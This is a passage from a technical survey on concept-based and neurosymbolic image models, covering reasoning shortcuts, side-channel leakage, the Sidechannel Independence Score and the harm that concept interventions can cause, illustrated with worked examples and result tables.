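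More data does not always help. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained three kinds of neurosymbolic model on every possible pair of digits and kept 30 runs of each that answered almost perfectly. When the network processed both images together, between 83% and 100% of these runs had learned a shortcut. Such a network can report "0 and 9" for any pair that adds up to 9. When the network processed each digit separately, no run learned a shortcut.

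Reading the digits separately did not prevent shortcuts when the data left out many pairs. With only 16 of the 100 pairs, each made of two even or two odd digits, the models' F1 scores were between 85% and 99% on the sums but below 1% on the digits. Shortcuts therefore depend on the rule, the combinations in the data, the network's architecture and the training loss.

A second task that uses the same concepts can remove the ambiguity. On another small set of digit pairs, models trained only on sums had digit scores of about 0%, while models trained on both sums and products reached 98% or more. A few concept labels can also make a large difference. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares each image with labelled examples and needs only one per concept. On the task with only even or only odd pairs, the method raised the concept F1 score of a standard neurosymbolic model from 4% to 96%.

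The same problem arises in driving. If the rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, a model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time. If an ambulance then uses the same concepts with a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it may drive into a pedestrian.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues also trained a model on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. Adding concept labels to the training raised its F1 score on the concepts from 39.4% to 60.5%, but lowered its F1 score on the driving decisions from 71.4% to 68.2%. Choosing the version that made better driving decisions would therefore mean choosing the one that was worse at predicting the concepts.

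### When only the intended meaning fits

A concept bottleneck usually has to learn the rule that turns concepts into a label as well as the concepts themselves, which allows more wrong solutions. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained bottlenecks to say whether the sum of two digits is odd. In each training pair, the digits were both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. A model can get all of these right by reading each digit only as odd (1) or even (0) and subtracting the second reading from the first. An even digit followed by an odd one then gives −1, which never occurred in training.

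The table shows F1 scores for an ordinary bottleneck on the familiar kinds of pair and on the missing one.

| What training supplied | Familiar pairs | Even digit, then odd |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Answers and concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Answers, concept labels and training of the rule on true concepts | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels teach the model to read the digits, but they don't guarantee that it learns the right rule. This also applies to bottlenecks with full concept labels, such as the bird models. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the label predictor can use either one, and no one can tell from the training data which is right.

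Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, every model that fits the data as well as possible has the intended concepts and the intended rule:

- The input determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the answer.
- No unintended pairing of concepts and rule fits the training data perfectly, counting only pairings that assign definite values.
- The label predictor never becomes more confident when the encoder divides its probability between two descriptions that lead to different answers.

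The result guarantees the concepts only up to their order and the names of their values, so without concept labels, someone still has to work out which learned concept is which and whether 1 means "present" or "absent".

Real image data often don't meet these conditions. A photograph may not show the colour of a bird's belly, and the concept set may leave out information needed to determine the answer. The theorem is most useful for tasks with a known rule, where the readings that fit can be counted. Even for these tasks, deciding whether only the intended reading fits can be hard. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They also show that a quick check, swapping the meanings of two concepts at a time, can miss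 shortcuts that rotate the meanings of three or more.

A small set of images with true concept labels will reveal most reasoning shortcuts in a trained model, because the predicted concepts will be wrong. But when a model bases its beak score on plumage, the set will reveal this only if it includes birds whose plumage suggests a different beak from the one they have.

### Concepts that are harder than the task

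In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the common assumption that a network recognises simple things first and combines them into an answer. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the features of an image network. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks images that have the concept above those that lack it. They then adjusted the scores to what they would be if every concept were as rare as a single class.

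The median score was 2.3% for the bird attributes and 65.9% for the species. In a collection of everyday scenes, "bathroom" scored 43.3%, more than any of the five concepts that best explained it, including "toilet" (39.9%) and "bathtub" (11.1%). A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets and bathtubs probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by finding those objects first.

The adjustment for rarity makes common concepts look especially hard to detect. Suppose half of all birds have an attribute, and a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It classifies 92.5% of birds correctly. If only one bird in 200 had the attribute, only 8% of the birds the same detector flagged would have it. The bird figures are therefore consistent with the low concept error of the models that Koh and colleagues trained, but they show that many attributes are much less distinctive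 than the species they are supposed to explain.

### Whether people can use the concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested explanations on 125 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a photograph of a scene and ticked the concepts they could find. The interface added up the weights of those concepts for each of four possible classes, and participants chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

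| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

In the last column, each person's prediction in the concept groups is the class with the highest total. The researchers chose only photographs for which the true concepts gave the model's answer, so someone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The shortfall of about 35 points therefore comes from mistakes in recognising concepts. The advantage over example images is small compared with the wide variation between individuals.

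When asked how they would weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend staying below 32. The bird models' 112 attributes far exceed this, though about five concepts per class is well within it. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and developers looking for faults might accept longer lists. Radiologists would presumably recognise bone spurs more reliably than these participants recognised household objects.

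*Show and Tell*, a 2025 paper on a bottleneck that also locates its concepts in the image, reports a more recent study with 25 users. They saw the five test images with the highest score for a concept and rated from 1 to 5 whether the images had something in common and whether the concept's name described it. Users rated the bottleneck's concepts significantly higher than units of an ordinary network that an automatic method had named. Such ratings can expose a concept with the wrong name, but not one that relies on the wrong evidence. If a "webbed feet" score actually responds to water, its five highest-scoring images may all show ducks on a lake, and users would reasonably approve the name.

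## Disconnecting the side channel

Even a "webbed feet" score that responds to feet explains little if information about the label reaches the label predictor by another route. Some designs deliberately include such a route, called a side channel or, in some papers, a residual. It usually brings accuracy close to that of an unrestricted network, and researchers can disconnect it because it is a separate path.

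### Designs with an open path around the concepts

The simplest side channel is a set of unlabelled units beside the labelled ones. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) kept the 112 bird attributes and added 144 unlabelled units. The species error fell from 19.9% to 17.7%, close to the 17.5% of Koh and colleagues' unrestricted network. Adding only 16 units reduced it to 18.3%. With 256 unlabelled units and no labelled concepts, the error was 19.1%, so most of the accuracy was available without any concept labels.

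This design also has a less obvious side channel. In an ordinary linear label predictor, the weight of "red wing" for a species is the same for every photograph. Sawada and Nakamura use a second network to compute the weights from each photograph. Suppose the task is to recognise robins and the only concept is "has a beak", which is true of every bird. If the second network sets the weight to 5 for photographs of robins and to −5 for photographs of other birds, the model is always right, even though "has a beak" is the only concept in its explanation.

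Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, add a skip connection that carries the network's features past the concept layer to the output. They wanted high accuracy from few training images, not interpretability, and their hybrids were generally the most accurate models in the comparison. Each of their concept-based models got 15 or more attributes wrong in about half of the bird photographs, so good concept predictions can't explain the hybrids' advantage.

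Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that someone has already trained. They measure how strongly its features f(x) point in the direction of each concept, and fit a sparse linear predictor g to these measurements, f_C(x). In the hybrid version, they then freeze g and fit a second linear predictor, r, directly to the features, so that it corrects the errors that g leaves:

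$$\text{score}(x) = g(f_C(x)) + r(f(x))$$

Because g stays fixed, users see the same concept weights with and without r.

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use a temporary side channel in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*. They add unnamed vectors, train them to supply what the concept list lacks, and then pull them one by one toward words from a large candidate list. Once every vector has a name, no side channel remains to disconnect, and the test with random words becomes the relevant check.

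### Why the choice of concepts hardly matters

A side channel usually starts from the same features as the unrestricted baseline, so the model can reproduce the baseline's answers whatever the concepts contribute. In the hybrid post-hoc model, the concept part is linear in the features and amounts to w_C · f(x) for some weights w_C. If the best unrestricted linear classifier has weights w, the residual only has to learn the difference:

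$$w_C \cdot f(x) + (w - w_C) \cdot f(x) = w \cdot f(x)$$

In the earlier example, the best score for "wolf" was 3z₁ + z₂, but a bottleneck with "gsankm" as its only concept could produce only multiples of z₁ + z₂. Adding a residual of 2z₁ to z₁ + z₂ gives the best score. Any other concept would change the residual but leave the total the same.

The results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fit this explanation. Without the residual, Yuksekgonul and colleagues got 52.0% accuracy with 170 concepts learned from labelled images and 60.0% with 527 concepts from CLIP's text encoder. Adding the residual raised these figures to 68.0% and 69.1%, close to the original model's 70.1%, and reduced the difference in accuracy between the two concept lists from eight points to about one.

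Incomplete concept lists show the effect even more clearly. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) classified images of ten kinds of clothing using eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". These concepts can't distinguish between T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, or between sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. They separate the ten classes into only six groups, and the classes are equally common, so a model that uses only the concepts can classify at most 60% of the images correctly. Marcou and colleagues removed most of the concepts from two other datasets (the birds and photographs of 50 kinds of animal) and used a side channel of 20 yes-or-no units.

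| Task and concepts | Predictor on true concepts | Bottleneck without side channel | Bottleneck with side channel | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 concepts | 60.0% | 57.1% | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| Animals, 9 of 85 concepts | 76.2% | 68.4% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | 84.9% | 49.0% | 68.2% | 64.8% |

On the clothing and the animals, the models with a side channel come within a percentage point of the unrestricted network's accuracy and far exceed the accuracy that the true concepts allow. Marcou and colleagues' model was 92.8% accurate with all 85 animal concepts, so removing 76 lowered accuracy by only one point. On the birds, the true concepts again allow such high accuracy that a model's score can't show whether it uses extra information, but the same design without a side channel is 19 points less accurate.

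### Running the same model twice

A separately trained bottleneck shows what the concepts can achieve, but not how much a particular model relies on them. David Debot and Giuseppe Marra, in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this by running the same model twice. In the normal run, the label predictor receives the concepts c and a side-channel value z, both computed from the input x. In the second run it receives the same concepts, but z no longer depends on the input:

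$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\,p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid c,z)$$

$$p(\bar y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\,p(z)\,p(y \mid c,z)$$

The replacement can be an average over the training data or a value learned for the purpose. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two runs give the same answer.

In the OR task with c1 as the only named concept, the side channel z carries c2. The label predictor answers 1 if c1 + z is at least 1. The second run replaces z with its average, 0.5. When c1 is 1, both runs answer 1. When c1 is 0, the second run always answers 0, while the first answers 1 if c2 is 1. The runs therefore disagree a quarter of the time, and the SIS is 75%.

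A different model could ignore c1 and put the final answer in the side channel, answering 1 if z is at least 0.5. The average of z is now 0.75, so the second run always answers 1. It also agrees with the normal run 75% of the time, because 1 is the correct answer that often. Neither the SIS nor the accuracy of the second run distinguishes the two models, since both measures are 75% for each. If one answer is much more common than the others, the SIS needs to be compared with the agreement that a constant answer would reach. With 200 equally common species, a constant answer would agree only about 0.5% of the time.

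The SIS also gives an upper bound on how much of a model's accuracy depends on the side channel. If a model is 90% accurate and has an SIS of 95%, disconnecting the side channel changes 5% of its answers, so its accuracy is still at least 85%.

The SIS is an estimate from a sample of inputs. Debot and Marra give the example of a 60% score on 1,000 test cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. That interval is too narrow for the bound they use, Hoeffding's inequality, under which the estimate is off by ε or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives

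$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2000}} = 0.043$$

so the interval is 55.7% to 64.3%. An interval of plus or minus two points would take about 4,600 cases.

### Why other measures give different answers

Havasi and colleagues' completeness ratio also replaces the side channel's value, but with a guess based on the true concepts. If the concepts determine the answer, a side channel can carry the whole answer and the guess will still reproduce it. The ratio is then 1, even if the label predictor gives every concept a weight of zero. The SIS falls in this case because its replacement value contains no information about the input.

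Kalampalikis and colleagues measure how much the concepts and the side channel each reduce the model's loss. Each one's contribution depends on whether the other is already present, so they average over both orders of adding them. They call the concepts' share of the total reduction "Concept Channel Importance" and recommend keeping it above 0.5. For the clothing model it was 0.80, which suggests that the model relies mostly on the concepts. Yet when they shuffled the side-channel values among the test images, accuracy fell by 35 points. Shuffling also disconnects the side channel from the input, and the drop in accuracy means that doing so changed at least 35% of the model's answers.

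The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The clothing concepts narrow the ten classes to at most three, which removes 71% of the uncertainty about the answer. That leaves relatively little for the side channel to add, but for six of the ten classes, what it adds determines the model's answer.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made an earlier comparison of this kind by checking how often the residual changed their post-hoc model's answer. The model mostly gave the same answer with and without the residual when the concept part was confident, and they report that the residual changed answers only to correct mistakes. On CIFAR-100, however, those corrections raised accuracy by 16 points, so at least 16% of the answers depended on information outside the concepts. They acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

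The residual can also preserve information that a user tries to remove. In one test, every training image of a table also showed a dog, and the researchers deleted the weight of "dog" for the class "table". Across ten such cases, deleting the misleading concept and rescaling the remaining weights raised accuracy by 9.3 points without the residual and by 5.8 points with it. In a second study, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete, and the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 points without the residual and 9.4 with it. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that such a residual raised accuracy slightly but didn't make the model more responsive to corrected concepts.

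Disconnecting the side channel shows little if the concept scores leak. On the clothing task, an ordinary soft bottleneck with no side channel reached 91.2%, although the true concepts allow at most 60%. Opsahl and Antun made imperceptible changes to bird photographs that altered an ordinary bottleneck's species prediction in 57.4% of cases without changing any of its yes-or-no concept predictions. Debot and Marra guard against leakage by rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 and training the concepts without the label loss.

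### Penalising the use of the side channel

Debot and Marra tested five designs, including concept embedding models, whose vectors they count as a side channel. In one task, the models predicted from celebrity photographs whether a person is male, young or attractive, using other facial attributes as concepts. In the other, the models added two handwritten digits, using the digits as concepts.

The models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values on both tasks. Some reliance on the side channel was expected in the face task, where the concepts aren't enough to predict the label. But two digits always determine their sum, and models still used the side channel in the digit task, even when their label predictor was a neural network that could have learned to add. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for taking information from the concepts if the side channel carries the same information.

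The method may exaggerate this reliance. It replaced vector side channels with their average vector, which may never have appeared in the label predictor's training. Some answers could change because of that unusual input rather than because the model depends on the missing information.

To discourage models from using the side channel, Debot and Marra add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_Y + \lambda L_C + \beta\, D\big(p(y \mid x),\, p(\bar y \mid x)\big)$$

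D measures how far apart the two runs' probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the models that used neural label predictors added digits accurately without relying on the side channel. These models learned their replacement value during training, so SIS may have improved partly because the replacement was more suitable.

On the faces, the most accurate linear model reached 84.94% accuracy without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of its ten largest weights for "young" were on unnamed units without the penalty, whereas the large weights were on concepts such as "grey hair" with it. The penalty therefore made the rule much easier to read and lowered accuracy by 0.19 points. Weights are only a rough guide to how much the model relies on each unit, though, because an unnamed unit with a small weight can still matter if its values are large.

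Debot and Marra compared the penalty with two existing methods on the faces. In the first, dropout, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch off the whole side channel at random during training, so the label predictor has to learn to work without it. But using the side channel still lowers the loss whenever it is on. In the OR task, the model would learn to answer from c1 when the side channel is off and from both c1 and c2 when it is on, so the SIS would stay at 75%. This may explain why Kalampalikis and colleagues' models still matched the unrestricted network on incomplete concept lists, even when the side channel was off almost all the time during training.

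The second method, detach, uses Shang and colleagues' training procedure. The model's score is the sum of a concept part and a side-channel part. The procedure first makes the concept part as accurate as possible on its own, then holds it fixed and trains the side-channel part to improve the total, but nothing limits how often the side channel overrides the concept part's prediction.

Dropout raised the SIS only as far as it could without lowering accuracy, and detach raised it only slightly. The penalty raised it more than either, which is unsurprising because it trains the model on almost the same quantity that the SIS measures. The other two methods encourage the use of concepts but don't discourage the use of the side channel.

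### When a readable rule needs the side channel

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A model has representation interpretability if its answer depends only on quantities with a human meaning, which in these models are the concepts. It has functional interpretability if it computes the answer from the quantities it uses with a rule people can read, such as a linear sum or a few logical rules. A linear model that copies its answer from one unnamed unit has only functional interpretability, because the rule is clear but the unit's meaning is not. A neural network that uses only named concepts has representation interpretability, but people can't read the rule it applies to them.

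The two can conflict even when the concepts are complete. Debot and Marra illustrate this with XOR, a task whose answer is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is true. No linear rule on c1 and c2 gets more than three of the four cases right. A side channel with two units solves the problem:

| c1 | c2 | z1: c1 but not c2 | z2: c2 but not c1 | z1 + z2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
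| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule "add z1 and z2" is easy to read and always right, but it gives the named concepts no weight. If the four cases are equally common, each unit averages 0.25. Disconnecting the side channel then fixes the sum at 0.5, so the model always gives the same answer and its SIS is 50%. The side channel only combines the concepts in a way that the linear rule can't, and adds no information that they lack. A small neural network could compute XOR from the concepts alone, but its rule would be harder to read.

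When adding digits, the linear models were again either accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. They had a separate yes-or-no output for each possible sum. If both digits are 0 or 1, deciding whether the sum is 1 is the XOR problem.

A linear rule could avoid this conflict if the model chose the sum with the highest score instead. For digits d₁ and d₂, let the score of each possible sum s be

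$$s\,(d_1 + d_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

This score is linear in the digit concepts, and it is always highest for the correct sum. For the digits 4 and 5, the score is 40 for a sum of 8, 40.5 for 9 and 40 for 10. So the conflict in the experiment came from both the yes-or-no outputs and the linear rule.

Logical rules are another option, since two rules, "c1 but not c2" and "c2 but not c1", are enough for XOR. Debot and Marra tested a design that learns a set of logical rules, but it failed to learn suitable ones for addition. When they supplied rules from a decision tree trained on the true digits, the design's accuracy and SIS were both nearly perfect. Such a rule set can be long, because a sum of 9 alone may need a separate rule for each of the ten pairs of digits that add up to 9.

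## Correcting concepts by hand and watching the answer

An intervention replaces predicted concepts with their true values, which gives the label predictor more information, whereas disconnecting a side channel removes some. Researchers usually simulate a person's corrections by using the dataset's concept labels. They correct more and more concepts on every test image and plot accuracy against the number corrected.

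The left end of this curve is the model's ordinary accuracy. At the right end, every concept has its true value. In an ordinary bottleneck, those values are the label predictor's only input, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling that the true concepts set. The order of the corrections changes the curve only between its ends.

A model that starts above the ceiling must therefore lose accuracy. In the OR task with c1 as the only concept, the leaky score allowed 100% accuracy because it was 0.3 when only c2 was 1 but 0.1 when both were 0. Replacing the score with the true value of c1 turns the 0.3 into 0, so the answer is wrong whenever only c2 is 1. This is a quarter of the time, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The score already gave the correct value of c1 when rounded to 0 or 1, so the intervention fixed no mistake and only removed the information about c2.

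### The first intervention curves

Koh and colleagues ran this test on their knee and bird models in 2020. On the X-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order chosen with validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a much larger change than any difference between the training regimes.

The independent model was slightly less accurate than the other two before any correction, but the most accurate once all ten concepts had their true values. It was the only one of the three whose label predictor had trained on true concepts. A joint model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1 showed the opposite pattern, and its error rose slightly when it received the true concepts.

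Replacing the three-layer label predictor with a linear one also made corrections less effective, although the two models were about equally accurate before any corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. A linear rule may be too simple to capture how radiologists combine the concepts, and errors in the predicted concepts may hide this limitation until someone corrects them.

Correcting the bird models took more preparation. No logit corresponds exactly to "true", so in the sequential and joint models Koh and colleagues set each corrected score to a very high or very low value from the training data. They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only when the body part was visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. The joint model that passed on probabilities gained more from corrections than the one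 that passed on logits. Koh and colleagues suspected that the arbitrary replacement values limited the logit model's gains. Overwriting its logits may also have erased information about the species that had leaked into them.

The paper calls the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species share the same attributes. With majority-vote labels, someone who corrects all 112 attributes has practically named the species. Accuracy can therefore rise with corrections for any model whose label predictor can identify a species from its attributes, whether or not its encoder looks at wings and beaks.

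### What a rising curve leaves open

Parisini and colleagues describe poor performance under intervention as a sign of leakage with "perfect specificity" but "poor sensitivity", meaning that a model must have leakage if its accuracy falls when someone corrects its concepts, but may have it too if its accuracy rises.

The OR task shows how a leaky model can pass the correction test. Suppose a model names both concepts, uses the leaky score for c1 and an exact score for c2, and answers 1 if the two scores add up to at least 0.2. It is right before any correction, after one, and after both. If a tenth of the images are too blurred to read, its accuracy starts lower and rises to 100% as someone fills in the true values. The curve looks ideal even though the score for c1 encodes the whole answer.

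Correcting a concept can be dangerous in practice because it can erase other information the model has stored in that concept's score. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may encode this in its score for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also erases the information about spread, which changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

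The test is even less reliable for concept embedding models, where Parisini and colleagues found that models with more leakage can respond better to corrections. Training these models includes corrections, each of which selects the one of a concept's two vectors that matches the truth. The network can therefore lower its loss by putting more information about the answer into the matching vector than into the other. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage, and found it on the bird dataset and one generated dataset, but not on three others.

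Suppose a blurred photograph could show either a hawk or a dove. The network could encode "hawk" in the vector for "hooked beak present" and "dove" in the vector for "hooked beak absent". Correcting the beak concept then selects the vector that encodes the right species, and the label predictor gets the species from that vector without applying any rule about beaks.

### The case for benign leakage

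Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can ruin interventions but argues that it doesn't have to. Concept lists are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. Lists from language models don't solve the problem, since bottlenecks built on them still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks. On this view, developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

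Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part that a correction overwrites, $\bar C_i$, and a remainder that it leaves alone, $R_i$, and if two conditions hold. *Sufficiency* means that the remainders together, R, supply what the concepts lack:

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$$

*Localization* means that a concept's own contribution to the answer is in the part that a correction overwrites:

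$$I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Here $\hat C_{-i}$ stands for the representations of all the other concepts and $C_{-i}$ for their true values.

In the OR task, let c1 be the only named concept and let a side channel carry c2. The side channel supplies the missing half bit, so sufficiency holds. Localization does not quite hold, because c1 carries 0.5 bits about the answer once c2 is known but only 0.311 bits on its own. Espinosa Zarlenga describes benign leakage as necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable, but this model is always right and responds to every correction as it should, even though it misses the localization condition by 0.19 bits.

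To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the model's loss on fully corrected concepts to its training objective:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\,\big]$$

The notation g(x | C := c) means the encoder's output after the true values have replaced the predicted concepts, with any side channel left as it was. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value this loss can reach is

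$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by putting more of the missing information into R, which is what sufficiency requires.

The loss does not enforce localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. During training, the true concepts appear in known places, and reading them there is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere. But a side channel that carries the complete answer also minimizes this loss, and then the named concepts contribute nothing.

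### What the experiments on 22 bird concepts show

The main evidence comes from the birds with 22 concepts, where the hybrid with 500 unnamed units reached 73.31% accuracy against the strict model's 47.61%, with almost equal concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga had trained this hybrid with the loss on corrected concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the strict model with all its concepts corrected, so it must still have been using information from outside the concepts.

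Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the two models' linear label predictors by counting how many of the five largest weights for each species belong to the same concepts.

| Models compared | Shared among the top five |
|---|---|
| Strict model and leaky hybrid | 4.31 |
| Two strict models with different random starts | 4.45 |
| Strict model and a hybrid trained without the extra loss | 2.01 |

By this measure, the leaky hybrid uses the concepts in almost the same way as a strict model, but the measure ignores every weight below the top five. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so five weights of 2 can raise a species' score by at most 10. Five hundred unnamed units with weights of 0.1 could raise it by 50 if they had the same range. The hybrid's named concepts are no better than the strict model's, so its 26-point advantage presumably comes from the unnamed units.

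Other leaky models failed the intervention test on the 22 concepts when trained without the extra loss. With all 112 concepts, the same designs improved under correction, though some only a little. A good intervention curve on a complete concept list therefore doesn't show how a design will behave on an incomplete one.

The extra loss made every design respond better to corrections on the 22 concepts, but it can't preserve leaked information that a correction overwrites. On animal photographs, using only 9 of the 85 concepts, an ordinary joint bottleneck with the extra loss was at first more accurate than the independent model, then lost accuracy as concepts were corrected. Hybrids and concept embedding models avoid this drop because their additional information survives a correction.

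### A network with no concept loss

In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took an unrestricted network and assigned one bird concept to each of 22 units in its second-to-last layer. The network had no concept loss to directly train these units to predict their concepts. But training did include the loss on corrected concepts, which is computed after the 22 units are overwritten with the true values. Concept labels entered training only through this loss.

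The finished network became more accurate when someone corrected its "concepts". Its units had also learned to predict the concepts to some extent, with an average score of 80.79%, compared with 50% for chance and 93.90% for the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga presents this as evidence that the loss encourages localization even without an explicit concept loss.

The result also exposes a limit of the test, which shows how the label predictor uses true values a person enters, but not how it uses the model's own scores when nobody intervenes. A non-linear label predictor could treat the two situations differently. Encoders rarely produce scores of exactly 0 or 1, so the label predictor could learn to use the concepts when it receives those values and the side channel otherwise. It would then respond perfectly to a complete set of corrections while ignoring the concepts in ordinary use. None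 of these experiments found such a model, but a curve of accuracy rising with corrections would not reveal one.

### Corrections that make answers worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, an October 2026 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga, Gregory Verghese and others, qualifies this defence. Christopher Banerji, one of its senior figures, also worked with Parisini on the leakage scores. The paper defines intervention harm as the increase in the model's average loss after a correction, and shows that sufficiency and localization do not prevent it.

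Suppose, for example, that the answer equals a single concept that is true half the time. The encoder gets this concept wrong in a random 10% of cases, and a side channel carries a 1 whenever the encoder is wrong. The label predictor reverses the concept prediction when the side channel is 1.

| Concept prediction | Share of cases | Side channel | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
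|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0 | Right | Right |
| Wrong | 10% | 1 | Right | Wrong |

Correcting the concept lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 90%. The correction doesn't change the side channel, so the label predictor still reverses the concept's value, which is now correct.

Both conditions hold exactly in this example. The concept determines the answer, so the side channel has no missing information to supply, and both sides of the sufficiency condition are zero. Given the side channel, the concept prediction carries one bit about the answer, as the true concept does, so localization holds too. An encoder that could compute this side channel could also have predicted the concept correctly, so training is unlikely to produce exactly this model. But a label predictor can learn to combine a side channel with the encoder's typical mistakes in less obvious ways.

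Verghese and colleagues prove a related result in which the harm has no upper limit. The answer in their example is a number, y = c + bu, where c is the named concept and u is a missing one. The side channel indicates whether u equals the *predicted* value of c, so the label predictor needs that prediction to work out u. With b = 3 and a concept error rate of 10%, the answer is off by 1 whenever c is predicted incorrectly. Correcting c makes the label predictor get u wrong instead, which puts the answer off by 3. The share of wrong answers stays at 10%, but the mean squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and it rises further with a larger b. In their construction, localization holds exactly, while sufficiency holds only approximately and gets closer to exact as concept errors become rarer.

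### When only some concepts are corrected

Training on fully corrected concepts would penalise both of these models, because it measures the loss at the right end of the curve, where every concept has been corrected. But few users will check fifty or a hundred concepts. Most will correct only the two or three that look wrong, and this loss doesn't directly constrain the model's answers after so few corrections.

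Partial corrections can lower accuracy even without leakage. Suppose the answer is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is true, and a strict model applies this rule. In 10% of images, the encoder misreads both concepts, but the two mistakes cancel out, so the model is always right. Correcting one concept leaves a single mistake in those images, and accuracy falls to 90%. Correcting the other brings it back to 100%. If the concepts are independent and true half the time, and the double mistakes occur at random, the scores carry no extra information about the answer. Parisini and colleagues' conclusion about falling curves is therefore more reliable when accuracy is lower after all concepts are corrected than when it only dips along the way.

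Verghese and colleagues first measured partial harm on generated data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen missing ones. This let them test all 120 orders in which the named concepts could be corrected. In hybrids trained without protection against harm, 84% of these orders raised the loss above its starting value at some point. Training with the loss on fully corrected concepts made the complete set of corrections helpful on average, but partial corrections could still do harm.

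They therefore add a second loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\; 0\big)\big]$$

S is a random set of concepts already set to their true values, i is one more concept, and ℓ is the model's loss on the answer. If that loss is 0.40 after three corrections and 0.55 after a fourth, the penalty is 0.15. If the fourth correction lowers the loss, there is no penalty. The penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept scores, so training can't reduce it by changing the concept predictions.

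For the birds, they drew 80 different lists of 50 attributes from the full 312 and trained three hybrids on each list, using features from CLIP. They tested 512 random orders of correction. When they used only the loss on fully corrected concepts, 91.2% of the orders contained a harmful point, and the largest harm averaged 0.0054. Adding the monotonic loss reduced these figures to 51.4% and 0.0004. Accuracy before any correction hardly changed, at 77.94% with neither loss, 78.21% with the first and 78.11% with both. Lists that left more of the species information unexplained led to more harm.

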